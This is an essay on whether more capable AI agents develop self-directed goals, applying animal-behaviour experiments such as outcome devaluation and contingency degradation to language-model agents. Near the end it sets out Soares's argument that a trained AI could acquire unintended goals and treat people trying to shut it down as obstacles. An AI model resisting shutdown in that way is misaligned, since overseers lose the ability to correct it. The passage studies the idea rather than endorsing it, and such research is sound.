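# Does broader capability bring self-directed goals? Testing goal-directedness in AI with tools from animal behaviour

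## What capability, goal pursuit and self-directed goals mean

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards some end over many steps, such as looking things up, editing files, running other programs and checking the results. Suppose that an online shop keeps charging some customers twice, and an engineer tells an agent to find and repair the fault. The agent works on the repair for a whole day. In another shop, an agent built on the same model has no requests left to handle and starts to compile a history of the shop's software, which nobody asked for. It goes back to the history whenever there is a gap between requests. The two agents may be equally skilled and equally busy, but the first got its goal from the engineer, while nobody gave the second the goal of compiling a history. A manager who dislikes what the first agent is doing can change its instructions, but it is much less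 clear what the manager should change to stop the second from working on the history.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. A program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so the model writes. On its own this changes nothing outside the text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools and often memory, so that it can act over many steps. Developers call the program that runs the loop a scaffold, and it works roughly like this:

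1. The scaffold assembles a prompt, which holds standing instructions from the company that operates the agent, the user's request and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a reply, often with some reasoning in it and usually with a command, such as one to open a file or run a test.
3. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model takes in the longer text and writes its next reply. The loop continues until the model writes that the work is done, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on time or text.

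A model's weights, the numbers set by training, ordinarily stay fixed while the agent runs, so whatever the agent carries over from its tenth step to its four-hundredth is in the text. Because that text cannot grow forever, many scaffolds also let the model write notes to a file and look them up later. Such an agent can lose its goal in a way that no animal can, when the line stating the goal drops out of the text.

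Training has two main stages. Developers first train the model to predict the text in a very large collection. Chai and Railton (2025), in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, stress that this stage is generic, since nobody programs in rules and the model learns its patterns from data. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

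Reinforcement rewards good outcomes, but the trained model may not act for the sake of those outcomes. It may instead have learned many habits, which are behaviours triggered by a situation because they were rewarded there before, regardless of what their outcomes are now worth. Biologists face the same ambiguity when a trained rat presses a lever, and they have experiments to resolve it.

### Four things that "autonomy" runs together

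Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is selected for, and adjusted to, the outcome it brings about. Even a simple machine can be slightly goal-directed. Chai and Railton count a robot vacuum cleaner as a modest sort of agent because it learns a map of the room, checks the dust and switches itself on and off accordingly. A speck of dust that follows the same path across the floor is not goal-directed, because it only moves where draughts push it.

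The word "autonomy" is more confusing because sources use it in different ways. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make up agency, and define autonomy as the capacity to exercise the other six "more or less independently". One of the six is the capacity to have or acquire goals, so their term covers both a system that works alone on a task its owner gave it and a system that finds its own tasks. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "autonomously" to describe installing and testing software without a person typing the commands. Neuroscientists tend to emphasise duration. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as "the ability to autonomously pursue goals over extended periods", so a mouse that raids a pantry day after day has agency.

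There are at least four abilities here:

- doing long tasks unaided, with no person stepping in before the end;
- persistence, which is continued pursuit of one goal through setbacks, distractions and lapse of time;
- choosing means and subgoals, that is, working out which smaller things to do for the sake of the larger one;
- choosing final goals, that is, settling what the work is ultimately for.

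Capability, goal pursuit and self-directed goals can easily occur separately. A model that writes a long program correctly at the first attempt has done a long task unaided, but its persistence wasn't tested because nothing went wrong. A ten-line script that retries a failed download every minute for a month is extremely persistent, but it doesn't choose anything.

The agent that repairs the payment system can have everything on the list except the last item. It works from morning to evening without asking the engineer a question. It returns to the double charges even after its first repair makes the fault worse and the test server goes down for an hour. Around noon it decides to build a small tool that replays last week's payments to reproduce the fault. Nobody mentioned such a tool, but the agent builds it to complete the repair the engineer asked for. An observer who saw only that hour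 of work might well conclude that the agent had started a project of its own. But if the engineer writes at five o'clock that the payments can wait and the search page is too slow, the agent drops the tool and turns to the search page.

An assigned goal is one given by a user, an operator or a prompt. It can be quite exact or very loose. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, passes on the advice to give Anthropic's model Fable explicit success criteria to check its results against, for which its coding tool has a command, "/goal". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gave a later version a much looser goal, asking for "the most impressive thing" to share with readers on the day of its launch. The model produced a video with a twist ending from that one prompt. It chose the subject, the form and the ending, but Mollick had still assigned the goal of impressing readers.

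A self-directed goal is a goal the system adopts and pursues although no current instruction gave it. A goal can meet this definition even if an earlier instruction started it. If the repairing agent kept working on the payments after the engineer had called it off, the original instruction would explain how the goal started but not why the agent was still pursuing it. A subgoal can also persist after it has served its purpose. If the agent copied the payment records to test its repair, then kept updating and guarding the copy after the repair was finished, maintaining the copy would have become a goal in its own right.

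"Adopts and pursues" also requires more than one odd action. Agents misread requests and do unrelated things, and such an error is not evidence of a goal unless later actions serve that goal too. Even the agent with the history is a less clear case than it seemed, because its standing instructions might include a line about keeping the shop's software in good order. The history would then be a far-fetched reading of an assigned goal. Showing that an agent has a self-directed goal requires checking the whole prompt and ruling out such readings.

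Under this definition, the goal may come from training. Humans get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing, and those goals are still theirs. Nicholas Shea gives a philosophical account of whether training can give a system purposes in some fuller sense. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of present AI systems from outside, and that these systems are free to choose only subgoals and plans. They add that nothing in the idea of agency requires this, since animals and humans also revise their final goals. Their observation about present systems describes how people use them and leaves open what the systems would do if people specified less.

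### How researchers measure capability

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and researchers usually estimate it from success on tasks. The broadest measure in common use is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale so that models from different years can be compared. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI soon found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the two years before it. This acceleration roughly coincided with the laboratories' turn to reinforcement learning. The effects of capability are therefore hard to separate from those of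 training, because the most capable models have also had the most training that rewards outcomes.

The other common measure is task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a task, records how long they take, and then has an agent attempt the same task several times. A curve relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*:

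P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the agent's results, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when a = b log t, so the "50% time horizon" is t = e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/b). On the fitted curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of succeeding at a task that takes a human expert two hours.

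METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously, though the name misleads people. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not make a thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. Such work requires some persistence, and the 2025 paper attributes the growth of time horizons partly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

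The best models have since exceeded the range that this measure reliably covers. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. This is because the test set contains few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR has now added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

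*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark score can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Time horizons do not quite avoid this problem, even though they are measured in real units of time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for the systems as the human time rises from about two minutes to thirty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human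 times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. So it is fairly safe to rank models by capability and ask whether their goals change with rank, but a claim that some tendency grows in proportion to capability would need a better scale than any we have.

### What "broader" adds to "higher"

Capability gets higher when a model can do harder tasks of a kind it could already do, and broader when it can do more kinds of task. A single score doesn't distinguish between the two. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the Epoch index by field for a slightly older set of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167.

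Some of the unevenness comes from training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction. In METR's latest tests, the models did badly at work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in a commentator's critique titled *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks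 with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Broader capability widens the range of goals a system can set for itself, which greater skill at a single task does not. A system that only plays Go may plan deeply and never give up, but it can only pursue goals within the game. To start a history of a shop's software on its own initiative, an agent has to recognise that such a history could exist and might be worth having, then judge what belongs in it without a program to check its work. This is close to the kind of work that current models do worst. If a model left to itself in an experiment sets no goals, it may have no tendency to set them, or it may be poor at thinking of anything worth doing. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because the second problem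 would shrink as models improve.

### The two questions

Time horizons and benchmark scores cannot show whether a model has self-directed goals, because every task behind them comes with its goal attached. Finding out takes other kinds of evidence, and there are two questions to put to it:

1. Do the experiments that tell whether an animal acts for a goal or from habit also work on language-model agents?
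2. Do more capable models pursue self-directed goals more often, or more persistently, than less capable ones?

Even if experiments from animal behaviour can show that an AI agent pursues goals, they would not settle whether broader capability brings self-directed goals. An agent might pass every experiment while working only towards goals that people had assigned to it. If newer models then turned out to be more persistent than older ones, they might just be getting better at pursuing assigned goals.

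## How animal researchers tell goal pursuit from habit

A hungry rat in a box occasionally presses a lever by accident. An experimenter starts giving it a food pellet after some of the presses, and within a few days the rat is pressing several times a minute. It may be pressing to get food, as an observer would conclude, but the Law of Effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago, could also explain its behaviour. According to this law, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it. The sight of the lever would then trigger pressing because past pellets had built that link, without the rat needing to expect anything.

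In the lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill points out that both accounts predict more pressing. Watching the rat for another month would therefore not decide between them. The lecture uses an example from William James: people sometimes take out their own latchkey on a friend's doorstep. Nobody wants to try the wrong key in a friend's door, so something other than the person's purposes must be producing the action. Researchers cannot wait for rats to make such mistakes, so they set up situations in which habit and purpose lead to different behaviour.

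### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation means making a learned action's outcome worthless, then testing whether the action declines. Several researchers tried it on lever-pressing rats in the 1970s without success. The first experiment to work was the one that Adams and Dickinson reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). It had three stages:

1. Training: hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived free, whatever the rat did.
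2. Devaluation: with the lever out of reach, the experimenters let each rat eat one of the two foods and then made it ill, until it refused that food. For the experimental group this was the food the rat had worked for. For the control group it was the free food.
3. Test: the lever came back, but no pellets of either kind arrived. The experimenters counted presses.

In the test, rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food. The same happened in a second version of the experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each training session instead of coming on separate days.

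The design rules out several other explanations. Every rat had been ill and had gone off one food, so sickness or general wariness cannot account for a difference between the groups. The rats fell ill when there was no lever to press, so none had learned that pressing leads to nausea. Withholding the pellets during the test matters most. If pressing had still produced the disgusting food, that unpleasant result would have weakened even a pure habit. With no pellets, a rat could press less only by combining its existing knowledge that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is now revolting. Adams and Dickinson also let the rats earn pellets again afterwards, and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

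Many laboratories now devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill rather than by making it ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 study, mice had 45 minutes with either the flavoured drink they had earned by pressing a lever or a different flavour. They could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced a drink. Each mouse went through both conditions on different days. After limited training, the mice pressed less on the day they had already had plenty of the flavour they used to earn.

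Pressing in the 1981 experiment fell but did not stop, as it should have if the rats had been pressing purely for the food. Pure habit doesn't explain the result either, because habitual pressing should not have slowed down. Dickinson concluded, in a passage quoted in Butterfill's lecture, that the remaining presses were probably habitual. Goal-directed and habitual processes can drive the same action at the same time, so a devaluation test measures how much of the pressing depends on the food's current value.

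Longer training shifts behaviour from goal pursuit towards habit. Adams later found that moderately trained rats pressed less for a devalued food, whereas rats that had earned 500 pellets pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual explanation: repetition slowly builds links between the situation and the response until the surroundings alone can trigger the action. An animal can therefore press a lever at the same rate at two times a few weeks apart, first to get the food and later out of habit.

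### Why the pattern of reward matters

Repetition is only part of the story. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, trace the early failures to the way the experimenters had scheduled the food. Those studies all used interval schedules, in which a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, much as a flower refills with nectar. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of paying off. Suppose a rat presses *B* times a minute and gets *Y* pellets a minute. On a ratio schedule

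Y = nB

where *n* is the chance that a press pays. On an interval schedule a commonly used approximation is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where *t* is the average wait for a new pellet and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. If *n* is 0.1, a rat that goes from 10 presses a minute to 20 goes from one pellet to two. With *t* and *a* both set to 1, the same extra effort on the interval schedule raises the yield from about 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95. The rat on the ratio schedule has good evidence that its pressing controls the food. The rat on the interval schedule has hardly any.

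Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat remembers how many presses and pellets occurred in each of a few recent stretches of time, and learns that pressing causes food to the extent that the two numbers rise and fall together. An older experiment by Dickinson and colleagues supports this. They matched pairs of rats so that a press was equally likely to produce food on either schedule, and devaluation still reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. The chance of reward per press, which is central to many theories of learning, therefore cannot determine whether an animal is goal-directed. The result was the same when they matched the number of pellets per minute instead.

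This idea also helps to explain why long training does not always turn an action into a habit. A well-practised rat with one lever presses at a steady rate and seldom finds out what happens when it stops. A rat with two levers, each producing a different food, keeps moving between them, and such rats remain sensitive to devaluation even when both levers are on interval schedules. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports that rats choosing between two levers shifted away from the one whose food they had just been eating, whether or not they had a history of cocaine. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats on a ratio schedule still pressed less after devaluation following at least 100 sessions, although individual rats changed in different directions over time.

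### Contingency degradation

Outcome devaluation changes what the outcome is worth and leaves alone what the action does. Contingency degradation does the opposite: the experimenter delivers the outcome whether or not the animal performs the action, then tests whether the action declines. The food is as good as ever, but there is no longer any point in working for it. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how much an action matters:

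ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|¬A)

P(O|A) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and P(O|¬A) is its probability without the action.

Suppose an experimenter divides a session into one-second slices and gives a rat a pellet with a chance of 0.10 in each slice with a press and never in a slice without one. The contingency is the difference between these two chances, 0.10 − 0 = 0.10. A rat that presses in 15 of every 60 slices gets an average of 1.5 pellets a minute, and if it stops pressing it gets none. If the experimenter then adds free pellets, with a chance of 0.10 in every slice without a press, the contingency falls to 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. The rat that presses 15 times a minute now averages six pellets a minute, 1.5 in the slices with presses and 4.5 in the others, and a rat that never presses also averages six.

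This is a good test because presses are rewarded exactly as often as before. A mechanism that merely strengthens whatever precedes a reward should therefore not reduce pressing. To respond correctly, the animal has to be sensitive to what happens when it does not press.

Free food could also reduce pressing by filling the animal up or keeping it busy at the tray, so researchers need a comparison in which free food arrives but the contingency stays intact. In *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, marmosets earned two different juices with two different actions. A response had a 0.10 chance of producing its juice, and each second without a response had a 0.05 chance of producing free juice. The contingency fell from 0.10 to 0.05 when the free juice matched the earned one, but when it was the other juice, responding was still the only way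 to get the earned kind. Since the monkeys got free juice in both kinds of session, any extra decline in responding when the juices matched must come from the weaker contingency.

Another check is whether the animal still wants the food. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, a 2026 study, reports that mice pressed much less after eight days in which food arrived at random times, but visited the food tray as often as before, so they had not lost interest in eating. That schedule was a less demanding test than the one in the worked example, because presses stopped producing food altogether, and a habit would eventually fade under those conditions too.

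Experimenters can make the contingency negative by having the action prevent the reward. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, healthy rats that had been pressing 13 to 16 times a minute gradually learned to press less, both when pressing had no effect and when it prevented food. Rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, also learned to stop when pressing prevented food, but they kept pressing at a high rate when it had no effect. It is evidently easier to notice that an action does harm than that it does nothing, and an animal can notice the first without noticing the second.

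### Beliefs, desires and failed tests

The two experiments correspond to the two parts of a definition that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990. An action is goal-directed only if it depends on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that outcome. Contingency degradation tests for the belief by changing what the action causes. Outcome devaluation tests for the desire, though an animal can pass this test only if it also knows which action produces which outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) use much the same definition in *Hierarchical Action Control*, requiring an action to be sensitive both to its causal relation to its consequences and to their value.

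*Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) discusses a version that also requires the animal to represent the outcome while it acts. The paper also describes evidence for causal knowledge from mazes rather than levers. Rats that wandered through a maze before food was put in it go straight to the food on their first run after discovering where it is. Rats without that experience need several attempts. Wandering had brought no reward, so it could not have built a habit of taking the right turns.

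Many animals do things that look purposeful but don't meet the definition. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small light signals food and pecked at the light. The experimenters then arranged that any peck cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that such an animal might reasonably go on believing that approach brings food, because it still gets some. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon resumes pecking just when not pecking has been bringing food, which makes no sense if a belief about the effect of pecking controls its behaviour.

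Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that press for sugar solution while hungry and keep pressing at the same rate when they become thirsty, which looks like habit. But their pressing does change if they have previously tried both the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they don't know what the sugar solution is worth to them when they are thirsty.

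Tests that use illness to devalue a reward can also miss a goal. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which rats that had fallen ill once after drinking sugar solution kept pressing a lever for it, unless they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats responded less even without the second taste. To find out why the results differed, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one bout of illness, only the action nearest to the reward declined. The earlier action declined once the rats had tasted the sugar again. An experimenter who measured only the earlier action and skipped the second taste would have concluded that these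 rats had no goal.

Even a clear pass shows only that an action depends on its outcome, not why the animal wants that outcome. When a hungry rat works for food, the reason is obvious, because the rat arrived at the laboratory already wanting to eat and the experimenter taught it only what to press.

### Reversal, effort and trade-offs

Reversal learning tests flexibility. An animal learns that choosing the left-hand option brings a reward and choosing the right-hand one doesn't, and then the experimenter swaps them without warning. If the animal soon switches, it has no fixed preference for one side and its behaviour still responds to results. But an animal acting from habit can switch too, because the habit of choosing left weakens once it goes unrewarded, and the new rewards build a habit of choosing right. Even quick switching therefore doesn't show that the animal is pursuing a goal,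 since it might come from a high rate of habit learning.

A better design combines reversal with devaluation. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, rats first learned which of two levers produced which food. The experimenters then swapped the foods, retrained the rats for five days and devalued each food in turn. Both levers had produced food throughout, so a learned link between a lever and pressing it would not lead a rat to favour either one. A rat that was tired of grain could avoid the grain lever only if it had learned which lever now produced grain.

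The progressive ratio test measures effort by requiring more and more work for the same reward and recording where the subject stops, called the breakpoint. A rat might have to press a lever twice for one pellet, then four times, then eight, until it gives up. Comparing breakpoints for different foods shows which food keeps the animal working longest. A high breakpoint rules out indifference to the activity, but it doesn't rule out habit. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* compares a trained response to a moving body. The rate of responding, which corresponds to the body's speed, depends mainly on how closely reward follows the response. How hard the response is to disrupt depends mainly on how well the situation as a whole has been rewarded. If that is right, free food in a familiar box could weaken the connection between pressing and eating and still make the pressing harder to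 disrupt. An animal's persistence would then partly reflect how much reward it used to get in those surroundings, and treating persistence as a measure of commitment to a goal would overrate that commitment. A low breakpoint is just as hard to interpret, because a tired or clumsy animal may stop while it still wants the food.

Researchers can learn more from how hard an animal works for a reward when it also has an alternative. In *Willingness to work for sucrose*, mice pressed for a 10% sugar solution while the number of presses required doubled every four days, from two to four and then eight. Some of them were then also given a bottle of weaker solution, at 1% or 3%, which they could drink without pressing, and the experimenters tested which concentration was enough to reduce pressing. A mouse's willingness to keep pressing when the weaker drink is available better indicates how much it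 values the difference between the two than a count of presses alone.

That experiment is a kind of trade-off test, in which an animal gives up one good to get another or to avoid harm. The best-known examples come from hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and prefer some species of shell to others. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and they were less likely to leave shells of the preferred species. Elwood and Barry Magee later found that crabs were also less likely to come out when the water smelled of a predator.

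A simple reflex would produce the same response to the same shock, regardless of the shell or what was in the water. These results rule that out and show that several factors affect one decision. They don't show that a crab believes anything about what will happen if it leaves its shell. Evolution could have produced a mechanism in which shock makes the crab more likely to leave, while a good shell and the smell of a predator make it less likely, without the crab knowing anything about consequences. Heyes and Dickinson point out that well-adapted behaviour looks rational in the conditions an animal evolved for. To find out whether the animal's own knowledge is responsible, researchers need to test it where the usual connections no longer hold, as was the case for the pigeon.

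### Is a habit more than a missing goal?

All this evidence identifies habit by the absence of goal pursuit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that an animal may ignore devaluation for reasons other than habit. It may be confused, it may never have learned which action produces which food, or it may have noticed that no food is arriving and be trying things out. Researchers also infer habit when they find no significant difference between pressing for devalued food and pressing for food that is still valued, and a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference. Because no food comes during the test, all pressing eventually fades, so a long test tends to hide a difference that a short one would reveal.

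Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment in which about a third of the human participants responded much more for a food they still wanted than for the devalued one, while about two thirds responded roughly equally for both. The group as a whole showed a significant effect of devaluation, so the usual standard would have classed its behaviour as goal-directed, although most participants had shown no goal-directed control.

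The effect of long training has proved hard to reproduce in humans. One study of 31 people found that three days of practice left participants less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through extra practice, including two repetitions of that study, and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students so, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal that had protected it. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing it.

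In *Action Slips*, Wood and Mitchell used a different task, in which a coloured screen could prompt people to make a response that had been right during training but was now wrong. People did make such slips, but those with 240 training trials made no more of them than those with 24. When the experimenters put a cross over the picture of the worthless reward, the slips almost disappeared. People can act at once on being told which outcome has lost its value, so instructed devaluation is a fairly easy test for any subject that understands language, including AI models.

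Some researchers have looked for a firmer definition in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and chooses between actions by the current value of their results. A model-free learner stores only a running score for each action, based on past reward. Goal-directed action resembles model-based learning and habit resembles model-free learning, because a stored score cannot change when the food goes bad in the animal's absence.

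In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested whether 90 people's style of learning affected how readily they formed habits. Participants chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own "coin-box", but 30% of the time it led to the other one. When a choice leads to a paying box by this less common route, a model-free learner repeats the choice because it paid, while a model-based learner switches to the other picture because it leads to that box more often. After 200 trials, the experimenters announced that the container for one type of coin was full, so collecting more of that coin would earn nothing, though each choice still cost a cent. People who had used model-based learning were more likely to stop playing for the useless coins. How strongly people relied on model-free learning made no detectable difference.

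Only half of the proposed match holds up. Model-based learning goes with sensitivity to devaluation, but model-free learning didn't predict habit, and there are good reasons to doubt that model-free learning and habit are the same. A model-free learner still chooses the action with the highest value, whereas a habit in Thorndike's sense involves no valuing. Watson and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kevin Miller and others that counts both kinds of learning as goal-directed and attributes habits to repetition alone, but note that it has little direct experimental support. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* is more critical, and finds no coherent theory of how the two systems work and interact.

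*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) offers a rival account, in which practice joins single actions into sequences that run to the end once they begin. A goal can still select the sequence, but the animal no longer checks each step inside it, as when somebody who means to take off only their shoes also takes off their socks. In a two-stage choice task, people who had just won and repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even when the first had led somewhere else and the second no longer made sense. The account also predicts that a habit can separate into single actions again, and Dezfouli and colleagues report that heavily trained animals returned to goal-directed control when the test without food went on for long enough. An agent could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the experimenter devalued the result of a whole routine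 or of one step in it.

### Morgan's canon and its critics

When researchers cannot tell from the evidence whether an animal is pursuing a goal or acting from habit, they have often used a rule from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. He wrote in 1894 that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Morgan had a terrier that opened a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. He had seen the dog first do this by accident and get better at it over some weeks, so he could explain the behaviour by trial and error without assuming that the dog understood latches.

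Morgan's canon is meant to keep researchers from reading human motives into animals, and it explains why habit became the default explanation in this field, but it is hard to defend as a general principle. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that denying a mental state to an animal that has it is as much a mistake as attributing it to one that doesn't, and that preferring the lower explanation only trades one error for the other. It also isn't obvious which explanation is simpler. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that if humans and chimpanzees behave alike, a shared cause inherited from a common ancestor is a more economical explanation than two separate causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists the canon's status among the questions still under discussion.

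Heyes and Dickinson have a better argument for caution, one that doesn't depend on ranking faculties. Explanations that appeal to belief and desire are very hard to refute, because they can be stretched to cover almost anything, including a sunflower that turns towards the light. They therefore want anyone who offers such an explanation to specify what behaviour would count against it. Habit explanations should meet the same demand, since a researcher who attributes every action to some past reward, without identifying the reward or the situation that triggers the action, can stretch the theory just as far. For the rat, at least, both sides can specify in advance what would count against their explanation. The researcher spoils the sugar while the lever is out of reach, then puts the lever back, delivers no pellets and counts the presses.

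## Arguments for and against a link between capability and goals

A hungry rat in a laboratory has a goal of its own, but people disagree about whether a language model does. They were arguing about this long before they had agents to test. Some hold that a system cannot become very capable without developing its own goals, while others hold that it could become extremely capable and still get all its goals from its users.

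### Wanting as staying on course

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the first view in its plainest form in 2023. Critics were saying that language models had turned out not to want very much, and were asking when the people who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that these were really one fact. His argument runs roughly like this:

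1. A long task requires a system to bring about a particular, unlikely result in a large world that it sees only in part.
2. That world keeps upsetting plans in ways nobody foresaw, so a fixed list of steps won't do.
3. A system that took up a new target after every upset would seldom reach its first one. To succeed reliably, it must work out what went wrong, get round it and head for the same result again.
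4. Heading for the same result from many starting points and past many obstacles is what wanting amounts to in behaviour.
5. A system that gets better at long tasks will therefore behave more as if it wanted things.

The fourth step defines wanting without specifying what goes on inside the system. Soares borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. In the same sense, a chess program wants checkmate because it steers the game towards it whatever its opponent plays. Wanting of this kind comes in degrees.

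Soares finds the link almost tautological, which makes it hard to deny but limits what follows from it. The agent that repaired the payment system satisfied all five steps for a whole day, then dropped the repair when the engineer asked it to. The argument also depends on the obstacles being new. A system that had met thousands of faults in training might have a stored response to each, and it would appear to be steering until it met a fault unlike any of them.

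Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that an AI's target need not be the one that training rewarded. Early humans wanted food, warmth and admiring friends, and together these wants led to many descendants. Until humans invented birth control, aliens watching them might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. An AI trained to achieve one thing could likewise end up with several other goals that happened to go along with it during training. People trying to shut it down would then be another obstacle to those goals.

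Only this second claim links assigned goals to self-directed ones, and it rests on an imperfect analogy with evolution. Organisms had no description of what evolution was selecting for, whereas developers state a model's goal in words, change it from task to task and reward the model for pursuing whichever goal the text contains. The model might learn from this to pursue whatever the current instruction is, or it might learn something else that leads it to behave similarly only in training.

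The argument can now be tested. The best models can complete most of METR's long software tasks, so if Soares is right, they should show more wanting than the models of 2023 did.

### How training could produce goals

Even if capable systems must steer, some process has to make actual systems do so. Katja Grace (2021) raises this problem for a related argument, that inconsistent preferences are costly. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Grace points out that such an argument doesn't change an agent by itself. The agent can change its own preferences to avoid the losses, or designers and selection procedures can favour consistent agents.

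The essay *power seeking agents will likely be developed* describes how the second route might work in language models. When a model learns to predict text, the training procedure takes the earlier words as given and never rewards the model for writing something that makes later words easier to predict. The model may write convincing lines for a tyrant, but nothing in this training pushes it to seize computers in order to predict better. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits an action for its consequences. The longer the task, the more an action's later effects count compared with its immediate merits.

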